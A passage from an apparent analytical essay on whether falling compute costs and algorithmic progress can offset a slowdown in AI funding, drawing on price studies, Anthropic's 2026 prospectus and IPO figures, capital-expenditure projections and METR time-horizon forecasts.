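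A price per completed task would settle the matter, but Zhu couldn't establish one. Three versions of the index, each covering different months, gave a rise of about 36% a year, a rise of about 120% and a fall of about 38%. All three intervals include zero, so the price could have been rising or falling. Zhu had token counts from only one date, in the summer of 2026, and had to apply them to every earlier month. Zhu has withdrawn the per-task result reported in an earlier version of the paper. The new series include only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch's 13-fold estimate, so they can't refute it.

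The evidence that costs fall fast is therefore strongest for someone who always picks the cheapest model that reaches a given test score. Epoch AI's earlier estimates of how fast token prices fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score.

### How long a new capability stays expensive

Suppose o3's $350 an hour was right and the price of its capability then fell fivefold a year. The price would match the engineer's $120 after about eight months and reach $12 after about two years. The lag that Ord predicts can keep growing only if each new capability starts out more expensive per hour than the last. If starting costs doubled every year, each year's record horizon would take about five months longer to become affordable than the previous year's. The affordable horizon would still grow, at about 70% of the speed of METR's published one.

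Gundlach and colleagues tested how much progress remains if users never pay more per question. They measured how fast scores rose over time, then repeated the calculation with the cost of running the test held constant. At constant cost, scores rose only about half as fast on GPQA Diamond, 81% as fast on SWE-bench Verified and 85% as fast on the mock AIME. The last two test programming and mathematics, where developers have used RL most, and the researchers suggest that RL improved those scores without directly raising the cost of use.

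These figures hold constant what users pay, not what developers spend. The cheap models in the data came from companies with fast-growing training budgets. Distillation ties cheap models directly to that spending, because a small model can imitate a large one only after somebody has trained the large one. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training frontier models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If developers stopped training larger models, existing capabilities would probably keep getting cheaper for a while. Whether new ones would keep appearing depends on how much more developers could achieve with the same compute by improving their methods.

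### What estimates of algorithmic progress measure

Better methods raise effective compute without any new chips. Researchers disagree about how quickly, partly because they hold different results constant.

A 2024 study led by Anson Ho estimated that pretraining methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.8-fold a year. Spread over eleven full years, that total is closer to 2.5-fold a year. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true total may be about ten times smaller, because the largest models also tended to use the newest methods, which makes the effects of size and method hard to separate. Even then, the yearly gain would be about twofold.

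*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many tests into a single capability scale and estimates how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls. The estimated declines are faster than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. Measuring capability by test scores can show a faster decline than measuring it by loss, because training on more mathematics may raise a mathematics score without making the model much better at predicting ordinary text.

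Inference prices give a third measure of the gain. In their price study, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at models that anyone may download and run, since competition leaves their providers little room for profit. The price of reaching a given score with these models fell 4.6- or 4.7-fold a year, depending on the test. Excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, it fell a little over threefold a year. This doesn't imply that training also became three times cheaper, because a developer can lower the cost of use by spending more on training a small model.

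These rates are all imprecise. Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, warns that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold. It adds that most of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms.

The price of old capabilities can therefore fall 13-fold a year while methods improve 3-fold a year, because the price also reflects falling margins, cheaper chips and distillation from larger models. The 3-fold rate is the better guide to what a developer could do at the frontier on a fixed budget.

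### Gains that appear only at large scale

Even threefold may be too high for a developer whose compute stops growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to identify the inventions behind Ho's 22,000-fold gain. The team trained small models, removed one modern feature at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most features saved less than half the compute. All the changes together, including the switch to transformers, made training 7.9 times as efficient. That is less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate savings, because some of the improvements overlap.

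To explain the rest, the researchers compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. On the fitted curves, the advantage is about 77-fold at the compute typical of notable models in 2017 and 352-fold at the compute typical in 2023.

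The other change whose benefit grew with scale was the move from the model sizes Kaplan and colleagues had recommended to those Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, which contributes a factor of 3.7 at 2023 scale. All remaining changes together contribute a factor of 2.6. Multiplying all the factors gives about 3,360, or 2.1-fold a year, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that in logarithmic terms.

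Much of the apparent stream of inventions may therefore be one invention that became more valuable as budgets grew. The measured rate of progress then depends on the baseline. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, are about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers at any scale. A series of ever-larger models of this kind improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but shows no improvement relative to ordinary transformers after the initial doubling.

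A scaling law fitted to today's transformers already includes their advantage at scale, so a forecaster who also assumes a threefold yearly gain from better methods may count part of the benefit of larger budgets twice.

A large weakness of the experiment is how far it extrapolates. The biggest transformer had 29 million parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, training it takes about 1e17 FLOP, while the 2023 scale in the calculation is 1.3e22, or 130,000 times more. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by up to 25% and still found that the two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain, but a better-tuned LSTM could change the result further. Their total is also 6.5 times smaller than Ho's, a gap that better data might explain, and their analysis stops at 2023, before the reasoning models. The study shows most convincingly that a rate of progress measured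 while budgets were rising can't simply be applied to a period when they are flat.

### A budget that stops growing

Suppose a developer spends the same amount every year. If compute per dollar grows 1.4-fold a year and methods become three times as efficient each year, the developer's effective compute grows 4.2-fold a year (3 × 1.4), or tenfold every 1.6 years.

By Ord's figures, the industry's effective compute was growing about twelvefold a year, or tenfold every 11 months. If spending stayed flat, falling costs alone would sustain about 58% of that growth rate, measured on a logarithmic scale. Halving the reducible loss would then take 2.7 years instead of 1.6, under the replication's version of the Chinchilla law.

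A flat budget would take a little over five years to match the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The 70-fold steps between GPT generations counted only physical compute, and methods were improving as well. Over the three years between GPT-3 and GPT-4, a threefold yearly gain from better methods adds another factor of 27, which makes the whole step about 1,900-fold in effective compute. With effective compute growing 4.2-fold a year, a flat budget would reach a factor of 70 in about three years, but that would match only the increase in physical compute.

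All of this assumes that methods keep improving at the old rate after spending stops growing. The next table relaxes that assumption, with hardware improving 1.4-fold a year in every row.

| Yearly gain from methods | Basis | Growth in effective compute per year | Time to a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ord's figure | 4.2 times | 1.6 years |
| 2.1 times | Total reconstructed by Gundlach and colleagues | 2.9 times | 2.1 years |
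| 1.7 times | Methods improve at half the old pace | 2.4 times | 2.6 years |
| 1.09 times | Only their gains that don't depend on scale | 1.5 times | 5.4 years |
| None | Hardware alone | 1.4 times | 6.8 years |

The fourth row spreads the factor of 2.6 over eleven years. That is probably too pessimistic because it leaves out better data, everything invented after 2023, and the chance of another large discovery. If the whole unexplained 6.5-fold gap also came from changes that work at any scale, the yearly gain would be about 1.3-fold and a tenfold increase would take just under four years.

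The difference between the top and fourth rows is large enough to decide the argument. If a tenfold increase takes 1.6 years, better methods and cheaper chips replace more than half of the current growth in effective compute. If it takes 5.4 years, they replace very little of it, and premise 2 holds for practical purposes.

### The compute that research needs

Testing new methods takes compute. The threefold yearly gain comes from years when laboratories could afford more and larger experiments each year, so it may have depended on rising budgets. If it did, freezing budgets would slow the growth of physical compute immediately and the improvement of methods somewhat later.

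This matters to different degrees for the two scale-dependent changes that Gundlach and colleagues identified. The transformer was already about eight times as efficient as the LSTM in their smallest comparison, so researchers with a modest budget could have recognised the improvement. The better balance between model size and amount of training text was much harder to see, because the balance that Kaplan and colleagues recommended was nearly as good within the range they tested and became clearly worse only at larger scales. DeepMind found the error by training hundreds of models, the largest about ten times the size of any in the 2020 study.

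Some valuable methods may look worse than existing ones in small tests, as Khatri and colleagues found in RL, and a laboratory that can afford only small experiments would discard them. But researchers first explored many of the standard features of language models at scales not much larger than those in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. A flat budget would also buy more experiments over time, because cheaper hardware would let the same money pay for about 40% more compute each year, and methods that make training cheaper also make experiments cheaper.

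The effects of a freeze would also take time to appear. In *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Redwood Research guesses that AI progress would slow perhaps two or three years after growth in compute did. During that time, a laboratory could shift compute from one large training run to many smaller experiments, but this would delay the next large model. The central quantity in formal models of a funding slowdown is how strongly research output depends on compute.

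### AI systems as researchers

Developers could also try to get more from a fixed research budget by having AI systems do the research. By the figures above, methods would have to improve about 8.6-fold a year under a fixed budget to keep effective compute growing 12-fold a year. AI systems would therefore have to make algorithmic research roughly twice as fast as it was before the freeze. If the freeze had halved the pace of research, they would have to speed it up about fourfold from that slower pace.

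Whether falling costs can take the place of rising spending depends on what holds research back. If researchers on a project spend half their time writing code and half waiting for experiments to finish, an AI system that wrote all the code instantly would double the project's speed. Better programming would not speed it up further, because the waiting time would remain. Further gains would have to come from choosing better experiments, learning more from each one or finding ways to predict the results of large experiments from small ones.

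*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. AI has long had feedback loops, in which current systems help to build later ones, but a self-sustaining acceleration is a much stronger condition.

The paper also distinguishes this condition from full automation, which some earlier writers treated as enough to meet it. If AI systems did all the work of human researchers but still needed ever more chips to find each improvement, research would be automated but would still depend on funding. The condition depends on elasticities, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. For example, if 1% more research effort made methods 0.5% more efficient, the elasticity would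 be 0.5. Research can accelerate without outside help only if each improvement adds enough to the next round of research to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding more.

In his Forethought essay, Ord suggests that laboratories may be racing through an inefficient period of scaling because they hope to reach systems that can improve themselves, though he expects self-improvement to level off at some higher capability. On this view, exponential investment is a temporary expense, but funding must still last until such systems exist, and a slowdown just before that point would be especially damaging.

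### Whether a falling constant is enough

In the same essay, Ord argues that better methods don't remove the basic difficulty, because each step still costs the same multiple of the one before. He points out that computer scientists don't consider an exponential-time algorithm much improved when someone lowers only its constant factor.

The comparison leaves out that this constant falls by a similar factor every year. Suppose reaching capability level n costs C₀ × kⁿ today, methods improve by a factor m each year and compute per dollar by a factor h. After t years the cost is

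C = C₀ × kⁿ / (m × h)ᵗ

If the developer's budget stays at C₀, the level it can afford is

n = t × ln(m × h) / ln(k)

The exponential fall in cost cancels the exponential rise in difficulty, so equal gains arrive at equal intervals with no growth in spending. On the hypothetical test introduced at the start, where each ten-point gain takes ten times the compute, a 4.2-fold yearly increase in effective compute adds about 6 points a year, and a 12-fold increase adds about 11.

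The formula therefore answers Ord's objection as long as m stays well above 1, but it does not guarantee that m will. If efficiency tripled every year for ten years, it would rise about 59,000-fold, and researchers would have to keep finding threefold savings in methods that were already far more efficient. Past rates are also less reassuring because they depend on the baseline. Methods can keep improving relative to an LSTM without improving on the models developers use now.

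Most of the evidence from Gundlach and colleagues fits Ord's claim that refinements leave the scaling behaviour unchanged. They found that transformers improved with compute at nearly the same rate with or without the post-2017 features they tested. But the move from LSTMs to transformers does seem to have changed that rate, and they estimate that this one change accounts for 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

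A change of slope increases the gain from each multiplication of compute, so it mainly benefits developers who keep increasing their compute. In these experiments, a developer limited to 1e16 FLOP gained only about 20-fold from all the progress between 2012 and 2023, compared with 3,360-fold at the 2023 scale. Another invention like the transformer would help a developer with a fixed budget, but it would also make larger budgets more worthwhile.

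## How long the money can keep growing

Customers and investors have supplied more money every year, so no leading laboratory has yet had to work with a flat budget. Premise 3 is that this funding will keep growing. How long it can grow depends on the kind of spending. One training run costs less than a thousandth of the industry's capital expenditure, and the two grow at very different rates.

### From one training run to a whole industry

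Bengio and colleagues put the cost of compute for a leading training run at about $500 million, and Epoch AI has estimated that such costs rose about 3.5-fold a year from 2020. These figures cover only the final run, and a laboratory also pays for experiments, abandoned runs and its staff's use of its models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) gives an estimate of $5.9 billion or more for Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, about five times as much as a year earlier. The estimate is rough because Anthropic runs all its work on one pool of chips and doesn't publish how it divides them.

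Serving customers adds to compute costs. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's Epoch AI analysis, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's compute spending has roughly tripled each year.

Capital expenditure is larger still, because it counts the full purchase price of chips and data centres, not just the cost of the hours a laboratory uses them. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Much of this capacity serves paying users through the companies' own products or the cloud services they rent out.

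| Spending | Latest figure | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| One leading training run | about $500 million | 3.5-fold a year |
| Anthropic's training, research and internal use | at least $5.9 billion in half a year | about 5-fold in a year |
| All of Anthropic's compute | nearly $10 billion in a quarter | 4-fold a year |
| Capital expenditure of the four largest firms | $725 billion planned for 2026 | 1.77-fold in a year |

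The rows overlap, since Anthropic rents some of its capacity from companies in the last row. They also can't all keep growing at these rates. Anthropic now spends about $40 billion a year on compute. If that quadrupled every year, it would reach $640 billion by the autumn of 2028. Around 2030 it would overtake the combined capital expenditure of all four giants, even if theirs kept growing at 77%. So for a few more years at most, laboratories can increase their spending faster than the companies that build their data centres.

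A laboratory whose budget stopped growing could still make its largest training run several times larger by moving compute away from other work. A run estimated at $500 million would take little more than 1% of Anthropic's yearly compute bill, though that estimate dates from 2025 and the newest runs probably cost more.

### The financing loop

OpenAI has described its finances as a loop in which compute produces better models, better models bring more customers, and the customers' payments buy more compute. Investors speed up the loop by paying for compute now in return for a share of the revenue they expect later.

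Whether the loop can last depends on how fast revenue grows compared with costs. Suppose each step in capability multiplies a laboratory's costs by k and its revenue by v. If revenue starts at R₀ and costs at C₀, then after n steps

revenue / costs = (R₀ / C₀) × (v / k)ⁿ

When v is smaller than k, even a very profitable laboratory eventually makes a loss. If revenue starts at twice costs, with k = 4 and v = 3, the ratio of revenue to costs falls from 2 to 1.5, then to 1.1, and after three steps to 0.84, which is a loss. When v equals k, the ratio stays constant, so a profitable company stays profitable, but a company that makes a loss will see the loss grow as fast as its revenue and costs.

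OpenAI reportedly had $13.07 billion of revenue, about $34 billion of costs and an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* in the newsletter capefearadvisors. OpenAI has not filed public accounts, so these numbers are less certain than Anthropic's. If revenue and costs both tripled, the loss would reach about $63 billion. Revenue would have to rise almost eightfold to cover the tripled costs. Investors have to cover a growing gap until revenue has grown faster than costs for some time.

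The best evidence for OpenAI's optimism is that its revenue has so far kept pace with its compute spending. Annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, as Sherwood News reported in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026), slightly more than the threefold yearly growth in compute spending. In September 2026 unnamed sources told Axios that annualised revenue was near $70 billion, which OpenAI did not confirm. If each equal step in intelligence is worth far more than the last, as Altman claims, that would explain such growth.

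But revenue may also be growing because more people are buying. It can multiply while a product spreads, even if each customer gets only a little more value from each new model. Once most firms that want a programming assistant have one, revenue can grow at the old pace only if new capabilities are worth much more to them, and we can't tell from sales so far whether they will be.

Revenue may not keep up with costs as models' time horizons grow. If customers pay for saved labour at a fixed hourly wage, a model that completes two-hour tasks is worth twice as much per task as one that completes one-hour tasks, so doubling the horizon justifies at most twice the cost. This calculation is too simple, because developers pay for training once and spread the cost over all their customers, and because a longer horizon can open up whole jobs that customers could not hand over before. Still, the optimistic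 case requires either that the value of a task rise faster than its length or that the number of tasks keep growing.

A laboratory also keeps only part of the value it creates, because it can charge a high price for a new capability only until competitors match it. If RL brings the largest gains on tasks whose results can be checked automatically, the market for those gains is much smaller than the whole economy. Direct measurements of how a model's value changes with its capability would help settle this question, but they are scarce.

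### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) contains the most detailed public financial accounts of a frontier laboratory. The company filed this prospectus with the US securities regulator on October 26, before selling shares to the public, and added third-quarter results in amendments in November.

| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue | Operating result |
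|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72 cents | −$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48 cents | +$1.0 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58 cents | −$0.6 billion |

Some of these figures are calculated by subtraction from filing totals reported in *Anthropic moves toward historic IPO as revenue reaches $16.3B* (Observer, Cyprus Mail, 2026) and *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (CNN Chile, 2026). Anthropic's revenue over the nine months was $33.2 billion, about 13 times as much as a year earlier.

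The net loss over the same period was $104 billion, but little of it came from running the business. About $94 billion came from convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. When Anthropic's valuation rises, the shares the lenders could claim are worth more, and the company must record the increase as a loss, although it pays out no cash. So the net loss grew largely because investors had become more confident. The operating loss, which excludes these charges, was $1.26 billion.

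Anthropic easily met the loop's condition over the year to the third quarter. Its revenue was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier, while its compute costs were just under five times as high. But between the second and third quarters, revenue rose 47% and compute costs rose 78%. If both kept growing at those rates, the company would soon be making large losses.

It may not continue. CNN Chile reports that Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on $5 billion of spending on short-term computing capacity, which costs much more than capacity under its long contracts, and $2 billion of non-cash charges for its donation programme. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. One quarter is also too short to show a trend, but it does show that the ratio can worsen for a fast-growing company.

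According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion, or about 15% of its revenue, on serving paying customers in the first half, and most of its remaining compute went into research and training. Anthropic could therefore make a very large profit for a while if it stopped developing new models, but customers would leave as competitors caught up. Part of its margin on serving customers comes from scarcity. Anthropic told investors that demand exceeded its available compute, so it has little need to cut prices.

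Anthropic has so far needed little of its investors' money. It had raised $141 billion by the end of September and still held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that the company's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of the year. Customers, rather than investors, have paid for most of Anthropic's compute, so the investors' money remains available for future spending.

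### What $900 billion of commitments implies

By November 10 Anthropic had signed contracts and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Observer reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027 and that much of the rest extends as far as 2045.

| Partner | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Google chips, leased through Broadcom | about $161 billion | five-year leases |
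| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 |
| Google Cloud | up to $114.5 billion | through 2033 |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | to April 2036 |
| Nscale and Lambda | up to $86 billion | through 2033 and 2034 |
| Microsoft | $31 billion | |

The first of these amounts comes from Parekh's *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"* (2026), and the others from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) and thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The SpaceXAI contract alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all its capacity is running, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. That is $37 billion a year, nearly as much as the company was spending on all its compute in the third quarter.

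CNN Chile reports that $447.5 billion of the $895.4 billion in commitments Anthropic had disclosed on November 2 falls due before the end of 2030. Subtracting the first year's payments leaves about $378 billion over three and a quarter years, or $116 billion a year, which is roughly three times the current rate of spending. This implies much slower growth than the recent fourfold yearly increases. To keep quadrupling its compute budget each year, Anthropic would have to sign far larger contracts than these within a year or two.

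To pay the $116 billion, Anthropic would need about $200 billion of revenue a year if compute kept taking 58% of revenue. That is three times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Growth of 10% a quarter would get it there by the middle of 2029, and revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter. The commitments look affordable as long as growth slows gradually.

A sudden slowdown would be much more dangerous, because Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it and can't cancel most of the contracts. Suppose a company with revenue of 100 expects to reach 300 next year and orders compute for 150. If its other operating costs are 45% of revenue, about what Anthropic's were in the third quarter, it would make a profit of 15. But if revenue reaches only 200, compute still costs 150 and everything else costs 90, so the company loses 40, a fifth of its revenue, even though revenue doubled.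 Ordering too little also costs money, because the company has to turn customers away or rent expensive capacity at short notice, as Anthropic did in the third quarter. Amodei was referring to this kind of error when he said that a slight miscalculation could sink the company.

Anthropic warns investors about much of this in the prospectus. It expects compute to remain its largest operating expense and says margins may shrink when new hardware arrives before the revenue it will support. It depends on a small number of suppliers, several of which compete with it. Kahawatungu quotes a warning that the company may have to raise more money "sooner than expected". thezvi reads the prospectus as a bet that better models will come from self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the research on their successors, and not only from larger training runs. Anthropic says in the prospectus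 that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve self-improvement.

### What investors paid

Investors had become more cautious by the time the prospectus appeared. Cyprus Mail reports that in late October some valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier, after the company showed them some of its results. Higher borrowing costs and doubts about returns were weighing on the whole sector. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, writes that the AI rally had slowed because of worries about capital expenditure and weaker demand.

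Anthropic still sold about 980 million shares on November 18 at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had proposed eight days earlier. It raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. The shares began trading on Nasdaq the next day at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, then lost part of that gain, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

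At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting employees' options and restricted shares. That is 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, and at the opening price the multiple was nearly 30. Buyers at such prices are paying mostly for future growth. Analysts disagreed widely about how much to expect. Morningstar estimated a fair value of $92 a share, and Melius Research set a two-year target of $155.

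Anthropic itself received about $79 billion from the offering, based on the figures in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and a separate private sale of shares raised $26 billion. With the money it already held, it has around $237 billion, enough to cover more than three years of payments at the first year's rate, or about half of everything due by the end of 2030. Even without new investment, Anthropic could keep raising its spending for a year or two. A loss of investor confidence would affect smaller laboratories without such reserves much sooner.

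The buyers in the private sale were AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, which make chips or sell computing capacity, so some of their money will come back to them as Anthropic pays its bills. It isn't improper for suppliers to finance a customer, but it makes this circular funding more fragile. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) adds that two clients, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. Both also sell it compute. If companies in this group lost confidence, Anthropic could lose investors and customers at the same time, and its suppliers would lose one of their largest buyers.

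OpenAI's public offering will be the next test of investors' patience. The company filed for it confidentially in June, and analysts expect it to list by early 2027. OpenAI probably depends more on that patience than Anthropic does, because it has reported a much larger operating loss relative to its revenue.

### Borrowing

Debt now pays for part of the AI build-out. Cyprus Mail reports that a debt-fuelled investment boom has unsettled stock and bond markets. It also reports a $40 billion deal in which SpaceX will lease AI chips and servers from the investment firm Apollo. Meta, by contrast, planned to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares.

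Lenders can't accept as much risk in the loop as shareholders can. A shareholder can accept a 70% chance of losing everything for a 30% chance of a tenfold gain, because on average the bet triples the money. A lender who charges 8.5% interest can't, because a success earns only the interest. Lenders therefore want steady income or assets that keep their value, and AI chips lose value as better ones appear. Borrowing can let a company spend more than it earns, but it also adds fixed payments that don't shrink when revenue falls short.

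Anthropic has borrowed little. At the end of September, its debt was $6.2 billion in convertible notes held by Amazon. Borrowing much more would be expensive. thezvi describes its bonds as rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, with riskier debt yielding around 8.5%. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026) instead describes BB+ as the rating the investment company Blackstone expects. In either case, lenders see a real chance of default, even though the company is worth over a trillion dollars.

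### Chips and electricity

The supply of compute next year is limited no matter how much money is spent, because chip factories and power stations take years to build. A sudden rise in spending therefore mostly raises the price of existing capacity. In its third quarter, for example, Anthropic needed capacity quickly and got much less for $5 billion than it would have under long contracts.

Data centres can't easily get electricity sooner because they need permission and equipment to connect to the grid. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that in June US regulators ordered all six regional grid operators under their authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users. Anthropic has promised to pay for the grid upgrades its data centres need and to bring new power generation online. Observer, citing the Financial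 Times, reports that Anthropic has also committed $3.4 billion to gas-fired generators, though Reuters could not verify this. Spending like this lets developers avoid some delays, but it raises the cost of each unit of compute.

These limits slow the growth of compute even when investors are willing to pay, and they keep companies from overbuilding as fast as their budgets would allow. They also make it harder to tell why spending slows, since a shortage of electrical transformers for the grid and a shortage of investors would look much the same in total spending.

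### Spending compared with world output

World output is roughly $120 trillion a year and grows by about 5% a year in current prices. The next table shows what would happen if that growth continued and the four largest firms kept raising their capital expenditure by 77% a year.

| Year | Capital expenditure of the four firms | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 0.6% |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | 1.0% |
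| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | 1.7% |
| 2029 | $4.0 trillion | 2.9% |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | 4.9% |
| 2032 | $22 trillion | 14% |
| 2034 | $70 trillion | 39% |
| 2036 | $219 trillion | 112% |

If the trend continued, by 2036 four companies would be spending more than the whole world produces. Their spending growth has to slow well before then. The world puts about a quarter of its output into investment of every kind, including houses, roads and factories, and the four companies would need all of that investment by about 2033.

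Growth will probably slow sooner still, because the purchases have to pay for themselves. If chips and data centres last five years on average, the four firms would need about $860 billion a year from this equipment to recover what they spend from 2026 to 2028. That figure excludes electricity, staff and any profit. Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace is $68 billion, and OpenAI's is about the same if the unconfirmed report is right. Advertising, search and ordinary cloud services will cover part of the difference, since much of the equipment serves them. But for spending to stay on this path until 2028, AI revenue would have to grow several-fold again within about two years, which it has done before, but from a much smaller base.

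If spending keeps growing at 77% a year, the strain should show around 2028 or 2029. That date depends heavily on the growth rate. At 40% a year, the four firms' spending would reach 5% of world output in 2033 instead of 2030, and at 25% it would do so in 2038. AI could also make the world economy grow faster, which would push the limits back, but output would have to grow at an unprecedented rate to keep up with spending that rises 77% a year.

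Compute would keep growing even if spending grew more slowly. A dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year as it did the year before, so a 77% rise in spending buys about 2.5 times as much new compute. If spending grew only as fast as world output, each year's purchases would still provide about 1.5 times as much compute as the previous year's.

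## What a funding slowdown would do to forecast dates

A drop from fivefold to 1.5-fold yearly growth in compute would be a severe slowdown, though not a halt. To estimate how a slowdown would change forecast dates, forecasters need a model of how capability depends on compute. Ajeya Cotra (2020) and Tom Davidson (2023) built influential early models. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) addresses the question most directly and estimates how slower compute growth would affect METR's time horizon.

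### How fast the horizon has grown

METR pays skilled people to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to how long the task takes people. The agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

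In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. Five of them show the trend.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (minutes) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

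In March, METR corrected a fitting mistake that had affected its measurements, according to the update log in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

The horizon's estimated growth rate depends on the starting date. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months. The doubling time is 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The horizon therefore grew 3.6-fold a year over the whole period and about 17-fold a year since 2024. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, which includes METR's results up to April 2026, gives doubling times of 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023.

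### From compute growth to horizon growth

Whitfill and colleagues start from two equations. One makes the horizon Y depend only on effective compute, with C for training compute and A for the efficiency of methods:

Y = F(A × C)

They don't assume any particular shape for the function F. The other equation describes how fast methods improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute spent on experiments. The constant λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder the next improvement becomes as methods get better. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of methods, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E stopped growing, A would keep rising for a while, but more and more slowly. If E grows steadily, the growth of A settles at the rate where E^λ and A^β rise equally fast:

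growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

At the recent pace, half of the adjustment to this rate takes only months. Now suppose that training compute and experimental compute both grow at the rate g, and let ε be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Then

growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g

From about 2018 to 2025, both the horizon and OpenAI's total research compute grew at a roughly constant rate. In this model, that can happen only if ε is constant, which makes F a power law. The horizon's growth rate is then proportional to compute's, so halving one halves the other. These are logarithmic growth rates, so halving a fivefold yearly rise gives a 2.2-fold rise (the square root of five), not 2.5-fold.

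Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at 0.454, and they cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. If methods stayed fixed, doubling the horizon would take about 4.6 times as much training compute, far less than the 49-fold increase needed to halve the reducible loss. If compute grows fivefold a year, methods improve about 4.6-fold a year, and the horizon doubles roughly every six months.

With a flat budget, progress would be much slower in the model than in the estimates in which methods keep improving threefold a year. Experimental compute would grow only as fast as chips got cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year, and the improvement in methods would soon slow to about the same rate.

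### How much later a milestone arrives

A work month is about 167 hours, so going from a 16-hour horizon to a work-month horizon takes 3.4 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, which is close to its recent pace, that takes about 14 months. If compute growth halves, each doubling takes eight months and the same increase takes 27 months.

| Growth in compute per year | Time for the horizon to double | Time from 16 to 167 hours |
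|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 4 months | 14 months |
| 3 times | 6 months | 20 months |
| 2.2 times (half the growth rate) | 8 months | 27 months |
| 1.5 times (spending grows with world output) | 16 months | 4.5 years |
| 1.4 times (flat spending) | 19 months | 5.4 years |

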